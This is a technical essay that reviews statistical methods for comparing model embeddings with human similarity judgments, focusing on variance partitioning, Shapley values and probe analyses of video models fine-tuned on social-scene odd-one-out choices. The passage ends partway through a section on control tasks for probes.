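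The most direct remedy is to measure the competing source more reliably. If A is an average of ratings, doubling the number of raters would raise its reliability from 0.70 to 0.82 (by the Spearman–Brown formula) and reduce B's false unique variance from 0.025 to about 0.010.

If A comes from a model, researchers can add embeddings from other models to the same regression. A second model as reliable as A would reduce B's unique variance by the same amount if its errors were independent of A's. The reduction is likely to be smaller, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. Xu and colleagues compared their language model with three other embeddings one at a time, so they didn't test whether it adds anything to all three together.

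Westfall and Yarkoni recommend *structural equation models*, which treat each measurement as a hidden true value plus error and estimate the relationships between the true values. They reanalysed data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' extraversion scores often each seemed to help predict people's behaviour independently, as if they measured different traits. This almost never happened in models that allowed for measurement error.

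These models need an estimate of each measurement's reliability. If there is none, Westfall and Yarkoni suggest trying a range of values to see when the conclusion changes. Allowing for measurement error also takes more data. In one case where the two predictors were strongly related, an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.2 required about 200 observations if the competing predictor was measured perfectly, 400 if its reliability was 0.8 and 2,300 if it was 0.4. Whole embeddings are harder to handle this way because reliability is defined for a single measure, and an embedding has many numbers of differing quality.

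### Random features and Shapley values

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, split a layer of the language model GPT-2 XL into about 16,000 features and used them to predict brain activity in eight people listening to stories. GPT-4 sorted the features by what activated them, and two people checked a sample. About 41% of the features were "semantic", meaning that they responded to words with related meanings. These features alone predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.304 for all the features.

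A group this large might predict well regardless of what its features had in common. Guo and colleagues tested random groups with the same number of features, which reached 0.198, and random groups with the same total variance, which reached 0.213. Size alone accounts for much of the prediction, but the semantic features clearly did better. The comparison by variance is strict because the semantic features account for 52% of the total variance, so any other group with that much variance must include some of them.

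They also calculated *Shapley values*, which average what a source adds over every order in which the sources could enter the regression. *qshap* (2026) gives the formula for source j among p sources:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|!(p − |S| − 1)!/p!] × [R²(S and j) − R²(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other sources, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of sources in S. With two sources, the Shapley value of each is its unique variance plus half the shared variance. The values always add up to the R² of the full regression.

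The semantic features had a unique variance of 0.048, or 52% of the full model's 0.092. Their Shapley value was 0.054, which Guo and colleagues report as 65%. However, the five Shapley values add up to only 0.083, and 0.054 is 59% of the full model's 0.092. The semantic features are by far the most important group on either calculation.

Guo and colleagues argue that Shapley values don't depend on how many features each group has. This is true only in the sense that the averaging treats each group as one source. A larger group can still have a higher R² because it is larger, so the random groups are a better check on the effect of group size than Shapley values are.

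Shapley values don't correct for measurement error either. In the example with one cause and two noisy measurements, B's Shapley value is its unique variance of 0.025 plus half of the shared 0.155, or about 0.10. That is four times its unique variance, even though B has no information of its own.

They are more useful for describing how a prediction draws on overlapping sources. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses them this way to study language models that answer surveys as invented people. The people's attributes, such as age and income, can stand in for one another in a regression, which makes the individual weights unstable. The researchers calculated each attribute's share from a ridge regression on all 14,000 invented people, then multiplied it by the score on held-out data so that overfitting would not inflate the total. They describe the result as a statistical breakdown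 of the predictions, not as evidence of a causal process inside the language model.

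## Video models against captions, before and after training on similarity judgments

Videos and captions, like language-model and human-derived embeddings, can each hold information the other lacks. In *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Garcia and Isik (2025) compared how well video models and caption embeddings predict which filmed interactions people judge to be similar. They then trained video models on these judgments and repeated the comparison. In 2026 they revised the paper under a new title and added more video models. They use variance partitioning to argue that training gave the video model information about social scenes that no caption embedding could supply.

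### From odd-one-out choices to a similarity table

The clips are McMahon and colleagues' 250 silent videos, each showing two people. On each trial, participants watched three clips and picked the one least like the other two, after being told to "focus on what the people are doing". The 245 participants made 49,484 choices, about 200 each.

According to the project page *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments*, each choice counts as three judgments about pairs of clips. Suppose the clips show a mother feeding a baby, a father rocking a baby and two men drumming, and the participant picks the drummers as the odd one out. The pair of baby clips gets a "similar" vote, and the two pairs that include the drummers each get a "dissimilar" vote. The similarity of two clips is the share of their votes that were "similar". If the two baby clips appeared together four times, with different third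 clips, and participants kept them together three times, their similarity is 0.75.

A single vote depends heavily on the third clip in the triplet. People will probably pair a hug with a wedding dance if the third clip shows someone mowing a lawn, but not if it shows another hug. A good estimate of how similar two clips are therefore needs votes from several triplets.

The 250 clips form 31,125 pairs and more than 2.5 million possible triplets, far too many to test. Garcia and Isik chose the triplet with the most pairs not yet covered from a random pool of up to 10,000, and repeated this until every pair had appeared at least once.

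They kept the usual split into 200 training clips and 50 test clips, which left 24,096 choices among training clips alone and only 368 among test clips alone. The other 25,020 presumably mixed clips from both sets. The test data are thin because the 368 choices give only 1,104 votes, spread over 637 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so those pairs average fewer than two votes each. A pair with one vote can only have a similarity of 0 or 1.

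### How captions compare with video models before training

Garcia and Isik built each model's table by calculating the *cosine similarity* of every pair of embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude, and equals 1 when the directions match. They scored each model by R², the squared rank correlation between its values and the human values over the test pairs, with no fitted weights. For video models, they chose the layer by cross-validation on the training clips.

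The best caption embedding came from MPNet, a language model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar embeddings. It scored 0.134, compared with 0.102 for TimeSformer and 0.058 for V-JEPA 2.1, a video model from Meta that learned to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a video. The instructions directed both the participants and the caption writers to what people were doing, which makes MPNet's higher score less surprising than Garcia and Isik suggest. They find it remarkable because the participants watched the clips without reading any captions.

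The captions' lead also depends on which models are compared. MPNet scored 0.134, the highest of 22 caption encoders, and the lowest scored 0.010. X3D-M, a small video model trained to recognise actions, scored 0.124, higher than every caption encoder except MPNet. In the first version of the paper, the eight video models averaged about 0.10, slightly above the caption encoders' average of about 0.08.

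The 200 training clips, which have far more judgments, provide stronger evidence for the captions. *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments*, a conference abstract by Garcia and Isik (2025), reports cross-validated scores of 0.170 for captions, 0.134 for the best image model and 0.127 for the best video model. Captions also explained the most unique variance of the three.

The same abstract reports that intimacy was the best single predictor of similarity among the human ratings, but follow-up analyses suggested that this was largely because some clips show children. Captions can easily convey that a child is present, and about a fifth of them contain the word "baby". A video model that learned to tell which clips show children would predict the judgments better, even if it learned nothing else about intimacy.

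### Training a video model on the judgments

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on a new task. Garcia and Isik used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable tables beside them. If W is a table of weights in one of the model's attention layers, LoRA replaces it with

W + BA,

where B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 weights, while B and A together contain 24,576. The adaptation can therefore change the layer's output in only 16 directions. For TimeSformer, Garcia and Isik trained 1.9 million numbers out of 123 million, or about 1.5%. With only 200 training clips, this restriction reduces the risk that the model will simply memorise them.

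The training objective has two terms, both based on the distance d between two embeddings, which is one minus their cosine similarity. The *triplet loss* uses one human choice at a time:

max(0, d(A,P) − d(A,N) + 0.2).

A and P are the two clips that the participant kept together, and N is the odd one out. If d(A,P) is 0.50 and d(A,N) is 0.60, the loss is 0.10. N is already farther from A than P is, but training continues to push N away because the gap is smaller than the 0.2 margin. Once d(A,N) reaches 0.70, the loss is zero and this triplet has no further effect.

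The other term compares many pairs at once. Garcia and Isik drew a set of 24 clips six times in each pass through the training data. For each set, they chose six clips and calculated the distances for all pairs that include at least one of them. This gives 108 pairs between a chosen clip and one of the other 18, plus 15 pairs among the chosen six, for a total of 123. The *RSA loss* is the negative of the correlation between these distances and the human ones, leaving out pairs that nobody judged. It uses the Pearson correlation because a rank correlation changes in jumps and so provides no gradient for adjusting the weights.

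The full objective is 0.7 times the triplet loss, plus, at the six scheduled steps, the RSA loss times a multiplier that grows from 0.3 to 0.7 during training. Garcia and Isik made 50 passes through the data and kept the version of the model that best fitted a held-out fifth of the training judgments. They did not train the model on ratings of intimacy, valence or any other attribute.

Garcia and Isik also trained TimeSformer with parts of the objective removed. The test score was 0.146 with the triplet loss alone, 0.121 with the RSA loss alone, and 0.162 with both. Because the RSA loss adds 738 comparisons per pass, they also trained a version that replaced it with 738 extra triplet comparisons, which scored 0.157. They conclude that the RSA loss contributes a different kind of information, but the 0.005 difference from the combined loss, measured on 50 clips, is weak support for that.

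Another reported measure is how often each model picked the same odd one out as the participants, where guessing would give 33%. The combined objective reached 74.5%, the triplet loss 70.7%, and the triplet loss with extra triplets 66.6%. Differences of this size could easily be chance, because a percentage based on 368 choices has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The combined objective's advantage over the version with extra triplets looks clearer on this measure, but that is partly because adding more data of the same kind apparently made the triplet model worse.

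### How much the fit improved

The table shows the squared rank correlations on the test pairs.

| Source | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| Best caption embedding | 0.134 | not fine-tuned |
| Noise ceiling | 0.213 | 0.213 |

After training, both video models score higher than the captions. Garcia and Isik estimated the uncertainty for V-JEPA 2.1 by resampling the 637 pairs 10,000 times. In this analysis, its score rose from 0.043 to 0.160 (these values differ slightly from those in the table), and the 95% interval for the increase was 0.065 to 0.173. The interval is too narrow because they resampled pairs instead of clips, but an increase this large would probably still be distinguishable from zero after correcting for that. Another conference abstract, *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models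 More Human-Like in Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2026), also reports gains for CLIP and VideoMAE, though not on an independent set of test clips.

The fine-tuned model's lead over captions is much less certain. Its score is 0.165, with an interval from 0.109 to 0.216 that includes the captions' 0.134. A paired comparison over clips could show whether the model's score is reliably higher.

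A model can lose old abilities when it learns a new task, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. To check for this, Garcia and Isik trained linear classifiers on frozen embeddings to recognise the 101 kinds of action in UCF101, a standard collection of video clips. TimeSformer's accuracy was 95.75% before fine-tuning and 95.70% after, and V-JEPA 2.1's rose from 78.17% to 80.31%. Fine-tuning therefore improved the fit to human judgments while preserving the information about actions that a new linear classifier can decode from the embeddings. The check doesn't test whether TimeSformer's original output layer would still name actions correctly.

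### Splitting the fit between video and captions

Garcia and Isik then predicted the human distances from V-JEPA 2.1's distances and the MPNet captions' distances, once with the original video model and once with the fine-tuned one. They report that the video model's unique part rose from 0.02 to 0.04 after fine-tuning, and the shared part from 0.03 to 0.11. The captions' unique part was 0.13 before fine-tuning.

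Fine-tuning changed neither the captions nor the human judgments, so captions alone must explain the same amount before and after, which is 0.03 + 0.13 = 0.16. If 0.11 of this is shared after fine-tuning, about 0.05 is unique to the captions. The 0.16 differs from the score of 0.134, presumably because the regression uses the distances themselves and not their ranks.

| Part of the variance | Before | After |
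|---|---|---|
| Unique to the video model | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Shared | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Unique to captions | 0.13 | 0.05 (calculated) |
| Both sources together | 0.18 (calculated) | 0.20 (calculated) |

The video model's score on its own rises from 0.05 to 0.15, but its joint score with the captions rises by only 0.02, so most of what the model gained was already available from the captions. If neither source acts as a suppressor, the formula for two sources implies that the correlation between the video and caption distances rose from about 0.2 to about 0.55. Coming to resemble the caption embedding is a real achievement for a model that only processes pixels and was trained without captions.

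Garcia and Isik also write that the total approaches the ceiling, "leaving little headroom for further alignment". This probably underestimates the room for improvement. Their ceiling of 0.213 is the square of the judgments' reliability, whereas the textbook correction would put it at the reliability itself, 0.46. Their calculation also excludes pairs with only one vote. Including them would lower the 0.46 ceiling, but probably not to 0.213.

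### Does the video model go beyond an ideal caption?

Garcia and Isik make the revised paper's most ambitious claim about the 0.04, writing that the fine-tuned model captures structure that "even an idealized caption embedding cannot reach". If they are right, people judge social scenes partly by things they see but don't put into words, such as, perhaps, the stiffness of an embrace, and the model has learned some of these things.

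Their main argument is that the unique part grew. They reason that if the model had only absorbed the kind of information that language carries, the shared part would have grown while the unique part stayed the same or shrank. Using MPNet to encode the captions also makes the test harder for the video model, because MPNet scored highest of the encoders on these same test pairs.

They support this with a control experiment in *distillation*, training one model to imitate another. They repeated the fine-tuning with similarities between caption embeddings in place of the human judgments. The resulting model scored 0.123, against 0.165 for the model trained on human judgments. This counts against the idea that any sensible set of similarities would have produced the same gain.

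However, the control can't show that the additional information is nonverbal. The caption embedding itself scores 0.134, so a video model that reproduced it perfectly would score the same, and 0.123 is close to that limit. A model can learn more from human judgments because they reflect whatever the participants noticed. Some of that may be impossible to put into words, but some may be easy to describe and either missing from these captions or lost when MPNet embedded them.

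Two further observations have the same weakness. In some triplets, the caption embedding agreed with the participants but the original video model did not. After fine-tuning, the video model agreed with them too, so in these cases it only matched what the caption embedding already achieved. Garcia and Isik also used *attention rollout*, which estimates how much each part of a frame contributes to a model's output. Before fine-tuning, the estimates for V-JEPA 2.1 often centred on one spot, such as one person's torso. Afterwards they covered both people, their hands and the direction of their gaze. This is consistent with the model representing the interaction better, but caption writers also describe who is holding what and who is looking at whom.

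### How well the captions measure verbal content

The captions in this comparison are far from ideal because each clip has only a few one-sentence descriptions. Encoders can also lose much of the captions' content. The same sentences explained 0.134 of the variance with MPNet and 0.010 with the weakest encoder. Verbal content that an encoder misses can be wrongly counted as unique to the video model.

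Better descriptions and encoders do make a difference for photographs. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, 2026) used judgments from eight people who had arranged 100 photographs by similarity. The researchers compared captions by crowd workers, averaging 11 words, with captions from five vision-language models, three of which averaged between 28 and 37 words. They embedded every caption with five language models trained only on text.

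All five kinds of machine-written caption matched the judgments better than the crowd workers' captions did. The best language models were two recent *text embedders*, which are trained to represent the meaning of whole sentences or documents. Some combinations of long captions and text embedders did better than every vision model in the study, and one came close to the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. With only the crowd workers' captions and an older language model, language would have appeared to explain much less of people's judgments.

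These results don't apply directly to Garcia and Isik's clips. MPNet is also trained to represent sentence meaning, and Garcia and Isik average the embeddings of at least five captions per clip, while Bavaresco and colleagues used one crowd worker's caption per photograph. When Bavaresco and colleagues averaged five in their analysis of brain activity, the crowd workers' captions predicted it about as well as single machine-written ones. Averaging can reduce the effect of careless wording, but it can't add details that every caption omits.

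The measurement-error formula from the previous section shows how much this could matter. Suppose the only relevant information in the video model is verbal content, which explains 0.28 of the variance in the human distances. The caption distances measure this content with a reliability of 0.57. Suppose also that fine-tuning only raises the reliability with which the video model measures the same content, from 0.18 to 0.53. The partition would then be as follows.

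| Part of the variance | Reported or inferred, before | Verbal content only, before | Reported or inferred, after | Verbal content only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique to the video model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shared | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Unique to captions | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The four values were free to vary, so the close match doesn't prove that this is what happened, but it does undermine the argument from growth. When captions measure verbal content imperfectly, a video model that gets better at measuring the same content will gain both shared and unique variance. Garcia and Isik's prediction that unique variance would stay flat or shrink holds only if the captions measure that content almost perfectly, which they needed to establish.

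### Whether the rise is larger than chance

The increase from 0.02 to 0.04 is also small for the amount of data. Garcia and Isik give an interval for the rise in overall fit but none for the rise in the unique part, so I can only estimate it roughly. A unique part of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.20 between the human distances and the part of the video distances that captions don't predict. If the 637 pairs were independent, the correlation's standard error would be about 0.04, and the 95% interval for the unique part would run from about 0.015 to 0.077. The same calculation for 0.02 gives 0.004 to 0.048. The intervals overlap widely. Both figures come from the same pairs, which makes their difference somewhat more precise, but the doubling could still be due to chance.

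The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 637 pairs come from only 50 clips, and each clip appears in about 25 pairs. Schütt and colleagues simulated the effect of ignoring differences between items by taking pairs of models that were equally good over 1,000 items and comparing them on smaller samples. When they used tests that allowed only for differences between people, they found a significant difference between the models in up to 60% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. They did not test resampling pairs, but that method also fails to show how the result would vary with a new set of clips.

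Garcia and Isik also fitted the regression to the same test pairs they evaluated it on. With two predictors, this inflates the unique parts only slightly. A useless predictor would get about 0.002 if the pairs were independent, and possibly more when they share clips. But a unique part can then never be negative, so a small positive value is weaker evidence than it would be on held-out data. The inflation can't easily explain the growth after fine-tuning, since it affects the figures from both before and after.

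### An experiment that could decide

Some of the statistical doubt could be removed without collecting new data. If the triplets were close to a random sample, about 4,700 of the unused choices involved two test clips and one training clip. None of these choices was in the training data, and each gives a vote on a pair of test clips. Adding them would raise the number of votes on test pairs from 1,104 to about 5,800 and cover every pair. A bootstrap over the 50 clips would then give a usable interval for the change in the unique part. Schütt and colleagues found in simulations that this kind of bootstrap was accurate with 40 or more items.

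More votes would not improve the captions, so finding out what the unique part consists of requires a different experiment. One group of people would watch new clips and choose the odd one out in each triplet, and another group would judge the same triplets from written descriptions alone. The readers' choices would measure verbal content without any encoder. Researchers could then test whether the video model explains anything about the viewers' choices that the readers' choices and several caption embeddings together do not. They would fit the regression on some clips and test it on others, with enough votes per pair to keep the readers' distances from being noisy too.

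The descriptions would have to vary in detail, because "an idealized caption" could always include more. A paragraph can convey the stiffness of an embrace, which a single sentence leaves out. Researchers could start with one sentence and add machine-written detail, as Bavaresco and colleagues did, or add short word tags. *Words are all you need?* (2022) tests such tags alongside free captions as a way to approximate similarity judgments.

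If the video model's unique part shrinks towards zero as the descriptions improve, the 0.04 mostly came from content that could be put into words but that the original captions missed. If it levels off well above zero and is reliably larger after fine-tuning than before, the model has learned something from people's judgments that detailed descriptions do not convey.

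## Probing the fine-tuned models for attributes they were never given

After fine-tuning video models on people's similarity judgments, Garcia and Isik tested whether intimacy, valence, arousal, dominance and communication had become easier to predict from the models' embeddings. They fitted ridge probes to the frozen embeddings, using the usual split of 200 training and 50 test clips. The clips and ratings were the same before and after fine-tuning, so any change in the scores came from the embeddings.

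### Two models and two lists of gains

The first version of the paper covers TimeSformer, and the revision covers V-JEPA 2.1. In the text of both versions, Garcia and Isik describe the changes but don't give the correlations.

| Attribute | TimeSformer after fine-tuning | V-JEPA 2.1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | among the two largest gains | gain |
| Dominance | among the two largest gains | gain |
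| Arousal | hardly any change | gain |
| Intimacy | already well predicted before | modest gain |
| Communication | modest gain | slight decline |

Only valence and dominance clearly improved in both models. Garcia and Isik give a third list of examples (intimacy, valence and communication) in their 2026 conference abstract on CLIP, VideoMAE and TimeSformer.

The two models' agreement on valence and dominance is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies, because both models were trained on the same judgments and tested on the same 50 clips.

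The disagreement on arousal and communication may also mean little. With 50 clips, the change in a correlation can easily have a standard error of 0.08, as in the earlier example of two models with similar predictions. If fine-tuning raised the true correlation for every attribute by 0.08, each attribute would still have a 16% chance of appearing to decline. If their errors were independent, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of the five appeared to decline. A slight measured decline for communication is therefore compatible with a real gain.

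The models may also have differed in what they encoded before fine-tuning. TimeSformer was trained on action labels, unlike V-JEPA 2.1. If arousal depends largely on what people are doing, TimeSformer may already have encoded most of the relevant information. In that case, the gains from fine-tuning depend on what a model's original training left out, and no single list of attributes describes what models learn from similarity judgments. Garcia and Isik fine-tuned five models, and reporting the same five probes for each would help separate stable differences between models from noise.

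The permutation test in the revision compares each score with chance, not with the score before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped. A probe that scores 0.45 before fine-tuning and 0.50 after would probably pass the test both times.

The control model, which was trained to imitate similarities between captions, failed to match the gains on four of the five attributes. This counts against the idea that any training on these clips would have raised the scores, for example by adapting the model to how the clips were filmed. The evidence is modest, because if the two models were equally good, the control would still fall behind on at least four of the five attributes about 19% of the time.

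The control also doesn't show that captions lack the information. Garcia and colleagues found that language models can predict arousal well from captions. But the control model learned only the distances between caption embeddings, which may mostly reflect the activity and the objects involved. A model may therefore learn these attributes better from human judgments than from caption distances, even if the captions describe the attributes well.

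### What "unseen" can mean

Garcia and Isik write in the first version that the model "learned attributes it was never directly trained on". This can mean that the training included no labels for those attributes or, more strictly, that nothing in the training signal was correlated with them. It can also mean that the model was tested on stimuli unlike those it had learned from.

Only the condition about labels holds fully here, since the fine-tuning used no ratings of any attribute.

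The condition about stimuli holds in part. The 50 test clips were not used to fine-tune the models or fit the probes, so a model can't have memorised people's judgments of them. But they come from the same collection as the training clips, so calling the probes "out-of-distribution", as the first version does, is misleading.

The probes are fitted to the same 200 clips used for fine-tuning, which probably lowers the fine-tuned model's probe scores. If fine-tuning clusters the training clips of crying babies more tightly than new ones, the probe learns its weights from tightly clustered embeddings and then has to apply them to more scattered ones. Researchers could measure this effect by fine-tuning on 100 of the training clips and fitting the probes to the other 100.

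The condition about correlation fails, and this matters most for the claim that the model developed these attributes by itself.

### How the judgments carry the attributes

In an earlier conference abstract, Garcia and Isik used RSA to test which rated features explained 25,623 odd-one-out choices among the same 200 training clips. Intimacy was the best single predictor, with an R² of 0.10 compared with a split-half figure of 0.252. Dominance, the distance between the two people and the size of the scene were also significant. On the study's project page, they rank dominance second and report that intimacy made the largest unique contribution in a regression with dominance, valence, arousal and whether the scene was indoors.

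Representing whatever makes clips look intimate or domineering would therefore help a model learn to reproduce these judgments. The model also gets a lot of information about how people judge each clip, because an average training clip appears in about 360 of the choices.

Garcia and Isik draw much the same conclusion in the first version, writing that the improvement suggests the judgments "were themselves shaped by these underlying factors". This describes the result better than spontaneous discovery does, because the people who chose the odd one out supplied *indirect supervision*, a training signal that carries information about an attribute without naming it.

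The probe results only partly match the earlier analysis, though. Dominance predicted the judgments, and its probe results improved in both models, as we would expect from indirect supervision. Intimacy predicted the judgments best, but its probe results improved little. This may be because its link with similarity largely reflected the presence of children, and a model trained to recognise actions may already distinguish a baby from an adult. Valence is harder to explain, because its probe results improved in both models but it isn't among the significant predictors in the earlier analysis.

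The low variance explained by valence distances in the earlier analysis is poor evidence that the judgments contained no information about valence. Suppose the 200 training clips show 50 kinds of action, with four clips of each, and the actions are evenly spaced from unpleasant to pleasant. People call two clips alike only if they show the same action. Fishing and drumming might be equally pleasant, yet people would still call them different. Valence distances would then explain only about 3% of the variance in the judgments. But an embedding that separated the 50 actions as people do would let a linear probe predict valence perfectly for new clips of the same actions.

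The real clips give the model many chances to learn this way. In Garcia and Isik's list of action categories, 21 clips in the full set of 250 are labelled "crying", 18 "laughing" and 9 "giggling". Participants who grouped the crying clips with each other and the laughing clips with each other would have taught the model a good deal about valence without being asked about it.

With other clips, similarity judgments can be close to valence ratings. In *Affective features drive human representations of social touch expressions during naturalistic viewing*, Lee Masson and Zhai (2025) asked 80 people to arrange one-second clips from the television comedy *Modern Family* by similarity. Most of the 125 clips showed people touching one another, from hugs to slaps. Ratings of valence, arousal and dominance uniquely explained 33% of the variance in the arrangements, out of the 52% that all the features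 explained together. Valence had by far the largest regression weight, at 0.59, compared with 0.14 for the type of action.

The selection of clips probably contributed to this. Only about 60 of the 661 candidate clips showed negative touch, but Lee Masson and Zhai wanted a balanced set, so 51 of their final 125 clips were negative. Positive and negative touch are therefore about equally common in the set, which gives valence more influence than it would have in a random sample of scenes. It would not be surprising if a video model fine-tuned on these arrangements became better at predicting valence.

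The gains in Garcia and Isik's study support the claim that training on similarity judgments can make some social-affective attributes easier to read linearly, even when no ratings of those attributes are collected for training. This could save work, since one set of judgments may help with several attributes. The gains don't show that a model can discover dominance or valence without human supervision.

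### Other ways for a score to rise

Even this limited claim assumes that the probe scores rose because the embeddings gained information about the attributes themselves. Researchers could test at least three other explanations for the rise.

A probe's score for an attribute can rise because fine-tuning taught the model a correlated property. Suppose dominance has a correlation of 0.6 with the presence of a child in a clip, because adults often direct children, and the embedding contains information about dominance only through the presence of a child. If fine-tuning raises the correlation between the probe's predictions and the presence of a child from 0.5 to 0.9, the score for dominance rises from 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This looks like a large gain for dominance, but it comes entirely from better detection of children.

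A few distinctive clips could have a similar effect on valence. A random set of 50 test clips would include about four of the 21 crying clips. If those four were two standard deviations below the average in valence, a detector that picked up only whether someone was crying would reach a correlation of 0.59 with valence, even though it would make the same prediction for the other 46 clips.

To check this, researchers would *partial out* the competing properties. They would use the training clips to predict dominance from the presence of a child, the type of action and the other rated attributes. They would then subtract these predictions from the dominance ratings of all the clips and fit the probes to what remained. If fine-tuning still raised the probes' score, the gain would involve something about dominance that the competing properties don't capture.

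This check makes the target noisier. If the dominance ratings have a reliability of 0.75, 25% of their variance is noise. Removing the 36% of the variance associated with the presence of a child leaves 64%, including the original 25% that is noise, so the reliability falls to 0.39/0.64, or about 0.61. Measurement error in the competing ratings can also leave some of their influence behind. The presence of a child and the type of action are easier to control for because a researcher can label them almost perfectly by hand.

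The correlations between ratings also limit how far one attribute can be separated from another. McMahon and colleagues chose not to reduce the correlations between features any further, arguing that many features go together in everyday life. People who are communicating usually face each other, so a probe for communication with everything related to facing removed may be testing for something rather unlike communication.

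**A pattern that becomes more prominent.** Ridge regression favours patterns that vary strongly across clips. Fine-tuning could therefore raise a score by enlarging a pattern that was already in the embedding. Suppose one pattern correlates at ρ = 0.6 with intimacy, and m = 100 other patterns have nothing to do with it. With only n = 200 training clips, the probe gives each irrelevant pattern a small weight by chance. If the penalty leaves a fraction k of the weight on the intimacy pattern and a fraction q on each of the others, the expected correlation on new clips is roughly

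r = kρ² / √[k²ρ² + (k² + mq²)(1 − ρ²)/n].

When all the patterns vary equally, k equals q, and the score is about 0.44 at any penalty. If fine-tuning makes the sum of squares 50,000 for the intimacy pattern and 5,000 for each of the others, then with a penalty of 50,000 the intimacy pattern keeps 50% of its weight and the irrelevant patterns keep 9%. The score rises to 0.59, although the embedding contains as much information about intimacy as before.

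This would still be a real change, and "linearly accessible" is a fair name for it, but it differs from learning something new about intimacy. Fitting the probes to more clips would distinguish the two, because the chance weights shrink as the training set grows. With 2,000 clips, the scores in the example would be 0.57 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after, so most of the gap would disappear, while a gap caused by new information would remain. Researchers without new ratings could fit the probes to 50, 100, 150 and 200 clips and see whether the gap narrows.

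A paired bootstrap over the 50 test clips would measure the uncertainty in each gain. A better check would be to divide all 250 clips into five groups and fine-tune five times, leaving out a different group each time, so that every clip is tested once. If the clips in each choice were close to a random draw, about half of the 49,484 choices would involve only the 200 training clips in any one round, so each round would have as much training data as before. Testing on 250 clips instead of 50 would reduce a standard error of 0.08 to about 0.036.

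A further experiment could test indirect supervision by removing one attribute, such as valence, from the training signal. Researchers would keep only the choices in which all three clips have nearly the same valence rating, so that differences in valence can't guide the choice. If ratings are roughly normal and the three clips must lie within half a standard deviation of one another, about 7% of the 24,096 training choices would qualify, or roughly 1,600. Researchers would then compare a model fine-tuned on these choices with one fine-tuned on 1,600 choices picked at random.

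If the valence probe improved only after training on the random choices, the original gain probably depended on people's use of valence. If it improved equally in both cases, the model learned valence as a by-product of learning something else. For example, a model could learn to group crying clips from three equally unpleasant videos, two of which show crying. The same procedure would work for dominance or arousal, and it would come closer than any current result to testing an attribute absent from the training signal.

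### Friendly and hostile triangles

Garcia and Isik also tested V-JEPA 2.1 on PHASE, a set of computer animations very unlike the filmed clips. In each animation, two simple shapes move around a flat space with walls, obstacles and objects, and may help, hinder, chase or ignore each other. The task is to classify their relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial, and chance accuracy is 33%.

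| System | Input or method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VisualRNN | video | 48% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 before fine-tuning | video | 55% |
| SocialGNN | exact positions, velocities and distances | 76% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 after fine-tuning | video | 81% |
| SIMPLE | a hand-designed model that infers the shapes' goals | 83% |
| Agreement among people | video | about 83% |

The gain of 26 percentage points is much too large for the choice of 100 test animations to explain. The 95% interval is 72% to 87% for the fine-tuned model and 45% to 64% for the original model, so the intervals don't overlap. Accuracy improved for all three relationships, and most for adversarial ones. The fine-tuned model's lead over SocialGNN is far less certain, since SocialGNN's accuracy of 76% falls within the fine-tuned model's interval.

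Garcia and Isik call this result "zero-shot", which normally means performing a task without any labelled examples of it. A model like CLIP could attempt PHASE that way by comparing each animation with the words "friendly" and "adversarial". Garcia and Isik instead trained a classifier on the embeddings of 400 labelled PHASE animations and tested it on the other 100. They left PHASE out only when fine-tuning the video model. The comparison between 55% and 81% is still fair, because both versions of the model had a classifier trained on the same labelled animations, but it measures how well a probe works after it is trained on a new kind of video.

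PHASE is a stricter test of generality than the five attributes, because its animated coloured shapes have almost nothing in common with films of babies and drummers. The changes from fine-tuning were not limited to the appearance of the people in the original clips. The animations also contain no smiles, tears or children, which rules out several shortcuts that might explain the gains for valence and dominance.

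The model could improve without representing friendliness, though. SocialGNN reaches 76% accuracy from positions, velocities and distances alone, so much of the task depends on tracking how two things move relative to each other. If the shift from one person to both in V-JEPA 2.1's attention maps carries over to the animations, the fine-tuned model would represent both shapes better, and a classifier with 400 labelled examples could learn the rest. That would be a valuable effect of training on human judgments, but a more basic one than learning what hostility looks like.

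A test without PHASE labels could distinguish these explanations. Researchers would fit a valence or dominance probe to the 200 filmed clips, as before, and apply it unchanged to the animations. If the valence probe consistently scored friendly animations higher than adversarial ones, the embedding would have a direction for pleasantness that applies to both people and triangles. If it failed while the classifier trained on PHASE still reached 81%, the fine-tuned model would have useful information about both kinds of video but no shared representation of valence that this probe could find.

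## Control tasks and negated sentences: two checks on what a probe has learned

A probe for valence may succeed by detecting crying, and a probe for dominance by detecting children. Language model researchers encountered the same problem earlier, and two of their experiments led to checks that also work for ratings of video clips.

### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the embedding and how much from the probe's ability to memorise. They studied ELMo, a language model whose embedding of a word depends on the rest of the sentence. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags such as "singular noun". A flexible probe could do well even if the embedding contained no grammatical information, by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag.

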